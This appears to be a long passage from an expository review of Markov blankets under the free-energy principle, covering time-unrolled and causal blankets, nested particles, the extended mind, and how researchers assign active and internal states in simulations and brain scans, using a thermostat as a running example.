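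We unroll a system in time by drawing a new copy of every variable at each time step, with arrows only from one step to the next. This turns the thermostat's ring into a network without loops, so Pearl's rules apply to it. They give the same independence as a blanket over whole paths, under the same assumptions about starting values and noise, but the record of the boundary only needs to run up to the present.

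The record can be short if the system forgets quickly. In the metal casing example, knowing the casing's temperature over the last time unit, instead of only now, lowers the correlation between the air and the circuit from 0.2 to about 0.03. With two time units, the correlation is below 0.005. A brain that remembers something for years would need a record going back years.

In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) defend the blanket at a single moment. They argue that a system has a steady state but is never "at" it, because any observation gives us new initial conditions. After we observe the boundary, the internal and external states can depend on each other even given the boundary's later state, until the effects of those initial conditions fade. In their simulations of a three-variable system, this dependence oscillated before disappearing, and it disappeared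 sooner when the random fluctuations were stronger.

This defence is compatible with the critics' argument. If the blanket is exact and we know only the boundary's present state, we learn nothing more about the outside from the internal states. We may learn something from them if we also know one earlier state of the boundary, just as rain and the sprinkler become dependent once we know the road is wet. In a system that obeys the flow equations, knowing the boundary's whole history removes the dependence again. Whether the brain "remembers" the cup in this sense therefore depends on how much of the boundary's past we know.

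### Causal blankets

Time-unrolled blankets, like blankets over whole paths, don't distinguish active states from internal ones. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) give a definition that does. They start with two processes measured at regular intervals, such as an agent and its environment, and work out the sensory and active variables from the data.

Two histories of the agent count as equivalent if they lead to the same prediction of the environment's next step, whatever the environment has done so far. The active variable records only which group of equivalent histories the agent's history belongs to. The sensory variable is defined in the same way, using the environment's histories to predict the agent's next step. Together the two variables form the causal blanket. Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has one and that it is unique, apart from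 how we name its values. Unlike the original theory, this construction doesn't require a steady state.

To apply the definition to the thermostat, we group the sensor reading with the room, as Rosas and colleagues do in their example, and the two voltages with the heater. If each variable depends only on the variables in its flow equation one step earlier, the heater's output is all we need to know about the thermostat to predict the room and the sensor. The heater's output is then the only active variable, and neither voltage counts as active because the definition includes only what the prediction needs. This settles which of the thermostat's three valid partitions to use.

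But if we sample the continuous thermostat, the answer depends on the interval. To predict the room one time unit ahead, we need approximately this mixture:

a − μ2/2 − μ1/6

For two time units, the mixture is roughly a − μ2 − 2μ1/3, and predicting the sensor takes a second mixture. Each interval has its own unique causal blanket, and both voltages contribute to it. By the same logic, a memory that changes what someone does next year is part of the active variable in a model with yearly steps.

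Sampling also makes a causal blanket less complete. If the heater flickers at random between two measurements, the flicker can warm the room before the second one. The heater and the room then change together in a way the earlier data don't predict. Rosas and colleagues measure this leftover dependence and list infrequent sampling as one possible cause. The greater this dependence, the less well a loop of sensing and acting describes the system. They also note that their definition has no explicit link to inference yet, so we can use it to identify which variables act on the environment without attributing beliefs to the rest.

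### Larger and slower things

Friston's 2019 monograph has a procedure for moving from small, fast things to large, slow ones:

1. Sort the states into particles.
2. Remove the internal states, replacing each with its expected value given the particle's blanket and treating its deviations as noise.
3. Find mixtures of the remaining blanket states, keep the ones that fade slowly, and treat the others as noise too.
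4. Use the slow mixtures as the states of the next level and sort them into particles again.

He applied it to his simulated primordial soup, which has 896 states. At the first level, these form 128 macromolecules with seven states each. At the next level, the macromolecules form 18 cell-like particles, of which only five have internal states. These in turn form two particles, only one of which has an internal state.

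The labels do not carry over from one level to the next. A slow mixture of blanket states can combine sensory and active states, and it can be either a blanket state or an internal state at the next level. Because step 2 removes all the internal states, even the interior of a larger particle is made of blanket states from the level below. Friston illustrates this with a city, where the flow of commuters is internal although each commuter has a boundary. The movement of a commuter's legs is active for the commuter but part of an internal process for the city.

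A commuter and a city are different particles, so the same variable can be an active state of the commuter and an internal state of the city without contradiction. Whether a variable is active or internal therefore depends on the particle. A neuron's release of a chemical signal, for example, can be an active state of the neuron and an internal process of the brain.

The procedure also assumes that internal states settle much faster than the slow changes in the blanket. This is plausible for a molecule whose parts vibrate rapidly while the whole molecule drifts slowly. It is less plausible for a person, whose memories can last for decades while their muscles change from moment to moment. Treating the person's internal states as fast noise would remove their memories from the model.

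### Fast inference and slow learning

The theory usually treats slow changes inside a particle separately from fast ones. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues assume that the flow stays the same over the period they describe, and distinguish fast inference about states from slow learning of parameters, the fixed numbers in the flow equations. In the brain, neurons' activity changes within microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, according to Parr and colleagues, while the strengths of their connections change over minutes to hours.

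Suppose that the second voltage controls the heater through a connection of strength w:

a′ = −a − wμ2

Over a minute, w is constant, so it has no label. Over a month, w may change, and we then have to add an equation for it and decide what kind of state it is. If w appears only in the heater's flow and no external state influences it directly, it can be internal. Learning would then be internal, like inference.

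Other slow variables are active. If dust gradually builds up inside the heater, less of its heat reaches the room. The room then follows η′ = −η + ha, where h falls as the dust accumulates. Over a long period, h is a variable of the thermostat that appears in the room's flow, so it is active. Similarly, a muscle contracts in a fraction of a second and grows stronger over weeks, and both changes affect how it moves things. Fast and slow variables can therefore each be either active or internal.

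Modeling a longer period can also add influences. Suppose that once a year an engineer connects the second voltage to a small lamp, which warms the room slightly. Between visits, the voltage does not directly influence the room, so it can be internal. A model of the whole year has to include the connection, so the voltage is active in that model even on days when the lamp is disconnected.

### Whether any timescale is privileged

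Drawing the line at the shortest timescale works as long as the list of variables stays the same. As the sampling interval shrinks towards zero, the voltage's influence on the room becomes negligible compared with the heater's, and the flow equations describe exactly this limit. In a real device, however, looking at shorter times reveals further steps, such as the heater's metal warming before it warms the air. Each new step can become the last one inside the particle and turn the previous one into an internal state.

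Friston holds that there is "no privileged scale" except the one that matters for the thing in question. For an agent, that scale might be the time between acting and sensing the effects. The thermostat with the original, slower heater oscillates with a period of about 10.7 time units, which reflects the delays around the whole loop.

But this period is a poor guide to the line between active and internal states. An interval of 2 gives about five measurements per oscillation, enough to see it clearly, but at that interval the heater and the second voltage already influence the room equally. To separate them, we need an interval short compared with the delay in the heater, not the delay around the loop. Barnett and Seth similarly recommend choosing sampling rates to suit the system's timescales.

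Likewise, including the fast heater in the model barely changes the period or the heat delivered to the room, but it does change whether the second voltage has to be active. The timescale of the loop justifies leaving the heater out, but it isn't a reason to prefer the resulting labels.

In people, the two timescales are fairly close. Someone correcting a reach by eye takes about 150 milliseconds to respond to what they see, and a muscle takes tens of milliseconds to build up force. A model of the reach could reasonably include the build-up of force or leave it out. The nerve signal to the muscle could be internal if the model includes the build-up, but would have to be active if it doesn't.

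## Mental action and written notes: moving the boundary inward and outward

A commuter's leg movements are active states for the commuter but internal states for the city. Similarly, a single event in a person's head can be thought under one boundary and action under another.

### A particle inside a particle

Philosophers and psychologists use "mental action" to mean something people do inside their own minds, such as concentrating on one voice in a noisy room. In *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017), Thomas Metzinger describes a kind of control that does not pass through the sense organs or use the body outside the nervous system. In a commentary on that paper, Pezzulo (2018) adds that mental actions, unlike physical ones, do not directly change the environment. Under the flow equations, a variable with no direct effect on the senses or the outside world can be internal. Concentrating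 would then be an internal process, although it seems to be something a person does.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa account for this by placing one particle inside another. Suppose that you are listening to a friend at a party. You are the outer particle, and inside you is a smaller particle that monitors and controls your beliefs about what your friend is saying. With 1 for the outer particle's states, 2 for the inner particle's states and the noise left out, the equations are:

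- η′ = f_η(η, s1, a1)
- s1′ = f_s1(η, s1, a1)
- a1′ = f_a1(s1, a1, μ1)
- μ1′ = f_μ1(s1, a1, μ1, s2, a2)
- s2′ = f_s2(μ1, s2, a2)
- a2′ = f_a2(s2, a2, μ2)
- μ2′ = f_μ2(s2, a2, μ2)

Here μ1 encodes your beliefs about your friend's words. The inner particle senses those beliefs through s2, encodes beliefs about them in μ2, and changes them through a2. Each variable has one label for you and another for the inner particle:

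| Variable | For the whole person | For the inner particle |
|---|---|---|
| η, the friend's voice | external | external |
| s1, the ears | sensory | external |
| a1, the muscles | active | external |
| μ1, beliefs about the words | internal | external |
| s2, monitoring of those beliefs | internal | sensory |
| a2, control of those beliefs | internal | active |
| μ2, beliefs about those beliefs | internal | internal |

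The control variable a2 influences μ1 but not your ears or your friend's voice, so it can be internal for you, and it is internal if the active set is as small as possible. Under the same equations, a2 has to be active for the inner particle, because that particle's outside world includes μ1, along with your muscles.

### Passive and active metacognition

Metacognition means having beliefs about your own beliefs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call it active when an inner particle has active states that change the beliefs it monitors, and passive when it has none. Their example is someone who suddenly cannot taste their coffee, is surprised, and may introspect and act accordingly.

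Sandved-Smith and Da Costa divide the internal states into two groups, μ1 and μ2, in their mathematical example of passive metacognition. Because μ1 does not directly influence μ2, μ2 can encode beliefs about μ1 only through the sensory path. They write that passive metacognition cannot directly influence the beliefs it concerns, but their equations allow the flow of μ1 to depend on μ2. The example lacks a boundary around μ2 with its own active states.

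Sometimes we can supply that boundary without changing the system. Suppose that μ2 consists of two variables, p and q, and that neither directly influences the person's senses or muscles:

- p′ = −p + s
- q′ = −q + p
- μ1′ = −μ1 + s + q

If we treat p and q as one group, the metacognition is passive. But we can also draw an inner particle with s as its sensory state, q as its active state and p as its internal state. All four flow equations hold, and q now acts on μ1. Unlike the one in the party example, this inner particle shares its sensory state with the whole person, but that is consistent with the equations. Whether metacognition is passive or active can therefore depend on where we draw the inner boundary.

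Inner particles can contain further particles, each with beliefs about the level outside it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that the series must end, because each new level makes the particle's beliefs more complex and must improve its predictions enough to offset that complexity. They conjecture that every such particle has a "cognitive core" of innermost states that encode beliefs but are not represented by any deeper states. Only these states stay internal under every boundary in the series. Their argument is informal, and they do not identify the core with any part of the brain.

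### The sense of agency

A strange particle has to infer its own actions from its senses, but it may not realise that it causes them. Friston and colleagues imagine a fish that searches for food while believing that the water happens to carry food to its mouth. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that the fish would need an inner particle to know that it is acting. The inner particle has beliefs about the internal states μ1, and it can combine them with beliefs about the actions a1 to form a joint distribution, which shows how closely internal states and actions are related. They propose that this distribution is the particle's sense of agency, and they measure its strength by the mutual information between μ1 and a1.

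As an invented example, suppose the inner particle assigns a 50% probability to the person having intended to move. If it also assigns a 90% probability to movement matching intention, whichever the intention was, the mutual information between them is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If it assigns only 50% to a match, as expected by chance, the mutual information is zero and the particle has no sense of agency.

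This measure has two odd consequences. If the inner particle becomes certain that the person intended to move, the mutual information falls to zero, even if the particle still believes that movement follows intention 90% of the time. The measure therefore implies that you would have no sense of agency if you knew your own intentions perfectly. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable caused the other. When a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks, your brain soon registers the kick, so its state and the movement are correlated. But the reflex runs through the spinal cord, and you don't feel that you decided to kick.

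Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with people's behavior in a task where they must work out which of several on-screen squares they control. They have not tested this prediction. They also have not worked out exactly which flow equations give nested particles the beliefs they describe, and they leave simulations of those beliefs until the equations are known. Testing for an inner particle in a real brain would require estimating the flow from recordings and then looking for the inner boundary. They expect to find groups of neurons that start the chemical changes by which the brain adjusts how strongly other neurons respond.

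### A simulation of wandering attention

A different kind of simulation of mental action already exists. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that tries to keep its attention on a task. The lowest of the model's three levels infers what the agent is perceiving, the middle one infers whether its attention is focused or has wandered, and the top one represents how aware the agent is of its own attention. The agent's attention determines the precision, or weight, of its perceptual evidence. The agent can also choose a covert action, which redirects its attention without moving anything outside the agent.

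In the simulation, the agent's attention drifted, and the agent noticed and refocused. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a review of predictive models of such feelings, compares these cycles with those of people practising mindfulness meditation and calls the simulation a proof of concept. Sandved-Smith and colleagues left fitting the model to people's behaviour and brain activity for future work.

The model specifies what the agent believes and which actions it can choose, but not which parts of a brain directly influence which others. It therefore doesn't show that a brain has a boundary around its control of attention. Similar cycles can arise without a level that chooses where to attend. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) describes a neural network with a parameter that sets the balance between the network's predictions and its sensory input. The parameter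 tended to switch in favour of predictions when the network's recent errors were small, which the study interprets as mind-wandering, and back in favour of sensory input when the errors were large. Cycles of drifting and refocusing are therefore weak evidence for an inner agent.

### Covert attention and eye movements

People can attend to something at the edge of their vision without looking at it. Suppose you expect a cup to be 30 cm away, but the signal from the corner of your eye indicates 40 cm. If you give your expectation and the signal equal precision, your best estimate is 35 cm. If you then attend to the cup without moving your eyes, and this triples the precision of the signal, your estimate becomes 37.5 cm because you give more weight to the same 40 cm signal.

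If you look straight at the cup instead, different light falls on each part of the retina, and the signal may now indicate 42 cm. Both methods help you locate the cup, but the eye's position directly influences a sensory state, while covert attention changes only how the brain uses the signal. In the theory's terms, the eye's position is therefore an active state for you, and covert attention can be internal. For a particle inside your brain that controls attention, covert attention is an action too. Limanowski and Friston's *'Seeing the Dark'* (2018) similarly connects introspective attention with precision and implicit mental action.

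Control of the inner ear also adjusts a signal, but it is active for the whole person because it acts in the sense organ. If a model leaves out the retina because the retina responds quickly, covert attention could become active too, much as leaving out the thermostat's fast heater made the second voltage active.

Covert attention can also have visible effects. In neurofeedback, people learn to control their brain activity by watching a display that responds to it. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* describes this loop as blurring the line between agent and environment. If we treat the electrodes as external, the flow equations still determine which variables are active and which are internal. The brain currents that the electrodes pick up are active, but a variable that controls attention can remain internal if it influences the display only through those currents.

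### Writing in a notebook

In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes the address of a museum in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of Otto's mind, an idea known as the extended mind.

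In a simplified version, Otto's brain controls his hand, his hand marks the page, he reads the page, and what he reads affects his brain. His brain also controls his legs, which change where he is on the street, and what he sees of the street affects his brain. Suppose that his hand does nothing but write, that nothing else affects or reads the page, and that different cells in his eyes register the page and the street. The labels are then:

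| Variable | For Otto alone | For Otto and the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the street | external | external |
| Eye cells that see the street | sensory | sensory |
| Brain | internal | internal |
| Legs | active | active |
| Writing hand | active | internal |
| Page | external | internal |
| Eye cells that see the page | sensory | internal |

Writing the address is an action for Otto, but for the larger particle made up of Otto and the notebook, it is an internal event, like Inga's brain storing a memory. When Otto reads the address, he senses the world, but the larger particle only passes a signal from one of its internal states to another. Walking to the museum is an action for both Otto and the larger particle.

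An ordinary notebook is less well sealed, which can change the labels for the larger particle. If the same cells in Otto's eyes respond to both the page and the street, those cells are sensory, because the street influences them. The page also influences them directly, so it has to be active. Writing can still be internal, since internal states may influence active ones. But if rain can smudge the page, the page is sensory, and the hand that writes on it has to be active. The hand is also active if Otto uses it to open doors. Including the notebook in the particle is therefore not enough to make writing an internal event.

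### Tetris moves that help players think

Even when the boundary stays at the body, a physical action can replace some thinking. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which players rotate and shift falling pieces of different shapes to fit them among those that have already landed. Kirsh and Maglio call a move pragmatic if it brings a piece closer to its place, and epistemic if it makes the problem easier to solve. In their version of the game, a new piece was only partly visible at first, so rotating it early could reveal its shape. Players could also rotate a piece to see whether it would fit, instead of imagining the rotation.

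Clark and Chalmers cite the study's timings. Rotating a piece by 90 degrees on the screen took about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 milliseconds to select the button. Rotating it mentally took about 1,000 milliseconds.

In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh later followed people as they learned the game. As players improved, they became faster but also reversed a larger proportion of their moves. This suggests that not every reversed move was a mistake. Some may still not have helped the player think, because fast players may also press a button once too often and correct it.

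Kirsh and Maglio distinguish moves made to change the game from moves made to think about it. Dividing the player's states into active and internal does not capture this distinction. The finger that presses the button is active whether the rotation puts a piece in place or only helps the player recognise it. Imagining the same rotation is internal.

### Hohwy's boundary at the nervous system

If the labels depend on the boundary, it matters which boundary encloses the mind. *The self-evidencing brain* (Hohwy, 2016) draws it around the nervous system. Hohwy argues that the brain infers the causes of its sensory signals, much as someone infers a burglar from a footprint in the snow. If a neighbour suggests that the footprint is a hoax, the footprint cannot settle the matter. The brain is always in this position, because its only evidence about the world is what reaches it through the senses.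 Hohwy concludes that the mind begins at the receptors that sense the outside world, the muscles and the organs, and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions of how the body will feel as it moves.

On this view the muscles are outside the mind, because the brain has to infer what they are doing. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy (2017) describes the limbs as hidden external states and treats action as inference inside the boundary. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, a forthcoming book, he still holds that the mind's activity takes place behind the sense organs. The contraction of Otto's hand as he writes is therefore external for his nervous system, active for his whole body and, if the notebook is well sealed, internal for Otto and the notebook together.

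Hohwy doesn't think his theory strictly rules out an extended mind, but he argues against the idea. One of his objections is that a notebook does not exchange predictions and errors with the brain the way the brain's own levels do with each other. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), replies that not every part of a mind has to do this. He imagines aliens whose brains store exact pictures of what they have seen. A stored picture does nothing until the alien retrieves and interprets it, much as Otto has to read his notes. Clark thinks we would still count the pictures as part of the alien's memory. If so, a notebook's inactivity is not a good reason to exclude it from the mind.

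Hohwy also argues that a mind has to keep its prediction errors low over the long run, so a gun doesn't become part of someone's mind just because they briefly reduce their errors by shooting a tiger with it. He expects the ordinary organism to do better over a lifetime than any combination of organism and tools. Clark answers with a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but part of the system that keeps the spider alive. He also notes that a caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, food and way of moving. If the same animal survives this change, its survival cannot depend on keeping one fixed boundary.

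Hohwy finds it unattractive that an object could be both part of a mind and something a mind represents, because this creates two overlapping agents. But he acknowledges a similar problem inside the head. The brain has many levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. If we leave out the lowest level, the rest still has a boundary and can count as a smaller agent. Hohwy suggests favouring the agent that best keeps itself within a limited range of states over the long run. He thinks this is most plausibly the nervous system, but he does not calculate how well the alternatives do this.

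Overlap between particles is no more of a problem for the partition here than it is with the commuter and the city. It becomes a problem only if we want to say that one of the particles is the mind. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that philosophical conclusions drawn from Markov blankets depend mostly on additional premises. Hohwy's rule for ranking agents is one such premise.

### Boundaries that shift

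Clark argues that no Markov blanket is privileged in itself, and that the right one depends on what we want to explain. Kirchhoff, Parr, the philosopher Julian Kiverstein and colleagues take a similar view in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018). They describe living things as blankets within blankets, from the parts of a cell through cells and organs to whole organisms, and sometimes to parts of the environment, with boundaries that are "neither fixed nor stable". They explore what such an arrangement would imply but do not show that it arises by itself, which they leave to separate simulations.

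One of their examples is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles in the hairs on its abdomen. Oxygen from the water can refill the bubbles. Kirchhoff and colleagues introduce the insect as one whose internal states include parts of its environment, but then place the bubbles in its Markov blanket. The flow equations support placing them in the blanket, because the water directly influences the oxygen in a bubble, so that oxygen has to be a sensory state rather than an internal or active one. For the insect to draw on the oxygen, an active state must also lie in between, such as the air in its breathing tubes. The bubble can therefore be part of the particle without being internal to it, as a notebook in the rain can.

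Kirchhoff and colleagues call a system with a blanket autonomous only if it selects its actions by their expected consequences. Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam can fall into step, and the beam can serve as the blanket between them, but the clocks are not autonomous because neither chooses anything. This requirement doesn't help us decide whether to draw the boundary around Otto or around Otto with his notebook, because both can plan a trip to the museum.

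Once the boundary, the variables and the timescale are fixed, the flow equations determine whether a state has to be active, and keeping the active set small settles the remaining cases. Without a boundary, the theory gives no answer to whether writing a note is an action or an internal event. Hohwy mentions one practical way to choose a boundary, which is to ask why one thing happened instead of another and look for the agent that made the difference. To explain why Otto's handwriting is shaky, the relevant agent is Otto, and his hand is active. To explain why he found the museum while another man with the same memory loss did not, we may need to include the notebook in the agent.

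## How internal and active states are assigned in practice

To apply the partition to a system, researchers have to choose a boundary, variables and a timescale. An engineer can decide which states are active and which are internal before building a robot. Someone who studies a simulation or a brain has to infer this from connections or recordings, often after deciding how many internal states to look for.

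### Choosing the labels when designing an agent

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* sketches a team of football-playing robots. For each robot, the designer lists the variables of each kind in advance:

- external: the ball, the opponents and the pitch
- sensory: signals from cameras, laser rangefinders and sensors of the robot's own posture
- control (active): running, kicking and signals to teammates
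- internal: beliefs about the ball, the opponents and the teammates' plans

The designer also decides how the internal states encode beliefs. For example, one number might stand for the ball's estimated position and another for the uncertainty of that estimate.

If we treat the whole team as one agent, kicking the ball is still active, but a signal that a player is ready for a pass becomes internal. In the paper, a variable is outward-facing if it connects the team to the rest of the world, and inward-facing if it connects the players to each other. All the inward-facing variables become internal states of the team, including some that were external to each player.

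Calling a variable a control state doesn't guarantee that it obeys the flow equations. If the control state is the position of a robot's leg, an opponent can change it directly by bumping into the robot, so it has to be sensory. If the control state is the command to the leg's motor, the opponent can't change it directly. The command influences the leg's position, which is sensory, so the command is active, as the designer intended. The paper's list of control states could refer to positions or commands, but its general diagram places control before the actuators, which fits commands better.

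### Friston's simulated soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems without assigning labels such as "active" and "internal" in advance. Each subsystem moves in two dimensions and has a position, a velocity and three chemical variables, which follow Lorenz's equations at a rate specific to that subsystem. Subsystems repel each other strongly when they are very close, and attract each other weakly if their chemistry is synchronised. Friction slows them, and another force pulls them towards the centre. Subsystems less than one unit apart also influence each other's chemistry, but Friston made a random third of all subsystems "closed", so they cannot influence the chemistry of any other subsystem.

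He then assigned the labels in five steps:

1. Run the simulation for 2,048 seconds and record which subsystems influenced which at any time in the last 256 seconds. This gives the matrix A.
2. Calculate the blanket matrix B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA and score the subsystems using its principal eigenvector, in which a subsystem scores highly if B links it to others that score highly.
3. Label the eight subsystems with the highest scores internal.
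4. Put their parents, children and co-parents in the blanket. The remaining subsystems are external.
5. Label a blanket subsystem sensory if any external subsystem influences it, and active if none does.

This assignment produced 8 internal, 38 blanket and 82 external subsystems. The internal subsystems formed a small loop, with the active ones around it and the sensory ones on the surface. Friston compares the arrangement to a cell whose skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane.

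The active label depends heavily on the closed subsystems. Two open subsystems that are close together influence each other's chemistry. If one of them is external, the other can't be active, because active subsystems receive no influence from outside. An active subsystem can therefore directly influence an external one's chemistry only if the external one is closed. Without the closed subsystems, active subsystems could influence external ones only through the sensory ones.

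Bruineberg and colleagues reproduced the figures with Friston's code. They point out that the matrix records only chemical influences, although the subsystems also push and pull each other, and that Friston gives no reason for leaving these forces out. Including them would change some labels. For example, a closed subsystem can't influence its neighbours' chemistry but can still push them. If it is external and pushes a subsystem labelled active, that subsystem should be sensory.

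Bruineberg and colleagues also describe the labelling rule differently, treating parents of internal subsystems as sensory and children and co-parents as active. Since most links in the soup run both ways, a neighbour of an internal subsystem is usually both a parent and a child, and would get both labels. Friston avoids this by considering only influence from outside. But his rule still allows internal subsystems to influence sensory ones, which the flow equations forbid. An open internal subsystem influences every sensory subsystem within its range.

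### What the tests of the soup found

Friston tested whether the internal subsystems carry information about the outside. He summarised their chemistry over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns and used these to predict the movement of each external subsystem. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real relation between them and the internal chemistry. For five of the 82 external subsystems, the prediction was better than the best one from the reversed data. The most predictable subsystem was the farthest from the internal ones.

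This is evidence of a statistical connection across the blanket, but it doesn't show the direction of that connection, because the patterns included internal chemistry from up to 16 seconds before and after each movement. Friston asks whether the internal states predict external events or cause them.

In another test, Friston closed either the active, the sensory or the internal subsystems and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. The cluster kept its shape when left intact but fell apart in the other three cases. Closed active subsystems left the interior, which let sensory ones invade it. Closed sensory subsystems drifted outwards, and closed internal ones moved out through the blanket. Friston had already found that closed subsystems end up at the edge of the soup, so closing any group near the middle might break up the cluster. The test therefore doesn't show that the three labels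 correspond to different functions.

Friston acknowledges that a system can have many blankets. He suggests that those of living things may be the ones with the lowest entropy, meaning their states vary the least. But he adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because a petrified stone has low entropy too.

### How many internal variables to look for

Friston chose to look for eight internal subsystems, and we have no independent way to check whether eight was right. But we can check his procedure on the thermostat, because we know which part is the heater.

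In the original ring, every variable influences one other variable and receives influence from one. All five variables therefore get the same score, and the procedure can't identify an interior. The tie breaks if we again add a wire from the first voltage, μ1, to the heater. As a fraction of the highest score, the scores are then 1 for the first voltage, 0.75 for the second, 0.59 for the heater, 0.37 for the sensor and 0.28 for the room. The labels depend on how many internal variables we ask for:

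| Number requested | Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ1 | s, μ2, a | η |
| 2 | μ1, μ2 | s, a | η |
| 3 | μ1, μ2, a | s, η | none |

If we ask for two internal variables, the procedure gives the expected answer, with the sensor as the sensory state and the heater as the active one. If we ask for one, the second voltage becomes active. If we ask for three, the heater becomes internal and the room becomes part of the thermostat's boundary. The procedure therefore separates the circuit from the heater only if we already know how many variables are internal. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point about choosing the interior in general. In their network of 20 variables, starting from a different internal variable gives a different blanket.

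### Models of neurons and brain networks

*Markov Blankets in the Brain* works out labels from the equations of existing models instead of from recordings. In a model of two connected neurons, each has a voltage and a conductance, which measures how easily ions flow through its membrane. From the point of view of one neuron, the labels are:

| Variable | Label |
|---|---|
| Its own conductance | internal |
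| Its own voltage | active |
| The other neuron's voltage | sensory |
| The other neuron's conductance | external |

The neuron's voltage has to be active because it directly influences the other neuron's conductance. The neuron's own conductance influences only that neuron's voltage, so it can be internal. The paper's assignment here matches the one that follows from the equations and the convention of keeping the active set small.

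*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* instead treats the synapses that receive a neuron's signals as sensory, and the axon and its terminals, which send signals, as active. Both accounts can be right about their own models. If a model includes the axon as a separate step, the voltage in the cell body no longer has to be active. Similarly, a nerve signal doesn't have to be active once a model includes the muscle.

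*Markov Blankets in the Brain* also applies the partition to cortical columns, which are small blocks of neurons that span the layers of the cortex. Within a column, the pyramidal cells near the surface are active states, and the stellate cells and interneurons are internal states. The deep pyramidal cells of a neighbouring column are sensory states.

For whole networks, the labels are harder to connect with acting and thinking. The paper treats the visual networks as internal, the attention networks as active and the sensorimotor network as external. It treats the default mode network, which is most active when people are resting or daydreaming, as sensory. The paper warns readers not to take the anatomy too seriously and says that the reverse assignment, with the sensorimotor network internal and the visual networks external, would be "equally valid". For the flow equations to still hold,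 the attention networks would also have to become sensory and the default mode network active. We therefore can't tell from the partition which of these networks controls behaviour. The paper notes that when the equations are unknown, as they usually are, researchers have to estimate the influences from data.

### Labels from brain scans

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) estimated these influences from 360 fMRI scans of one person, taken 3.22 seconds apart. The person looked at moving dots, stationary dots or a fixed point and did not have to respond.

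The researchers grouped points in the brain that were within about 4 mm of each other and summarised each group's activity as a single variable, which gave them 1,024 variables. They then used a linear model to estimate how strongly each variable influenced the others, ruling out connections longer than 32 mm. They removed a connection if the data favoured the model without it by at least 20 to 1, which eliminated nearly 60% of the connections.

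Because most connections between brain areas run both ways, Friston and colleagues always kept or removed both directions together. This choice is anatomically reasonable, but it makes the partition difficult to apply. With only two-way connections, active variables can influence external states only through sensory ones, as in the soup without closed subsystems. A variable connected to both an internal and an external state violates the flow equations whichever label it gets.

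To group the variables into particles, the researchers chose how many internal states each particle should have, using one at the first step for simplicity. They found the blanket around that internal state, set the particle aside and repeated the process until they had used every variable. They then built larger particles from the slowest patterns of blanket activity, as in Friston's 2019 procedure. The 1,024 variables formed 57 particles, which formed five larger ones, and these formed a single particle covering the whole brain.

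| Particle | Internal | Active | Sensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual areas (one of 57) | 1 | 29 | 44 |
| Upper part of the cortex (one of 5) | 6 | 71 | 87 |
| Whole brain | 8 | 0 | 24 |

A brain acts on the body, but the last row gives the whole brain no active states, which taken literally means that it is inert at this scale. The data include no muscles or surroundings for the brain to act on, and the procedure can only divide the recorded activity among the labels.

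The 57 particles are roughly the size of the brain areas that anatomists distinguish by their cells, and the five larger ones are roughly the size of lobes. Most of the 57 are also symmetrical between the two sides of the brain, partly because the researchers measured distances as if the hemispheres lay on top of each other, so matching areas on the left and right counted as neighbours.

Friston and colleagues first intended the method as a practical way to divide up brain scans. They found the theory, including whether the partition is unique, "too involved to support a simple and practical procedure". They present the results as a case study instead.

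### Labels that change over time

In all these procedures, a variable keeps its label for the whole period. This makes living things awkward to label, because they constantly replace their material. A molecule of actin can float inside a cell, join a filament that pushes on the membrane, and later break off and float again. If the labels belong to molecules, this molecule must be labelled active the whole time, even while it floats. Beck and Ramstead developed an algorithm that lets labels change from moment to moment.

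For a single object, the algorithm uses three small sets of hidden variables, which describe the object, its boundary and its environment. The object and the environment can't influence each other directly. At every moment, the algorithm labels each observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, as object, boundary or environment, and the label determines which set of variables explains the element's behaviour. An element can't change from environment to object without first becoming part of the boundary.

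Five balls with three possible labels each can be labelled in 243 ways at one moment. Over ten moments, there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations, although the rule about changing labels excludes many of them. Even with fixed labels, finding Markov blankets is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large system. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables until the results stop changing, rather than checking every possibility. Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times and keep the result with the best score.

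The score is the negative of variational free energy, so it rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. This free energy is a property of the researcher's model of the system, not of the system itself. Beck and Ramstead need the preference for simple explanations because, in their framework, every element has a blanket at every moment, so blankets alone cannot identify objects. They regard a label as good if it helps to predict and summarise data, and say that it need not have any deeper significance.

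They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. The table gives the results for the first three, including two different results for Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide:

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls in the middle of a collision | nearly still balls |
| Newton's cradle, next most common | moving ball on one side | nearly still balls | moving ball on the other side |
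| Burning fuse | flame | front and back of the burning zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | state near one lobe of its path | crossing between lobes | state near the other lobe |

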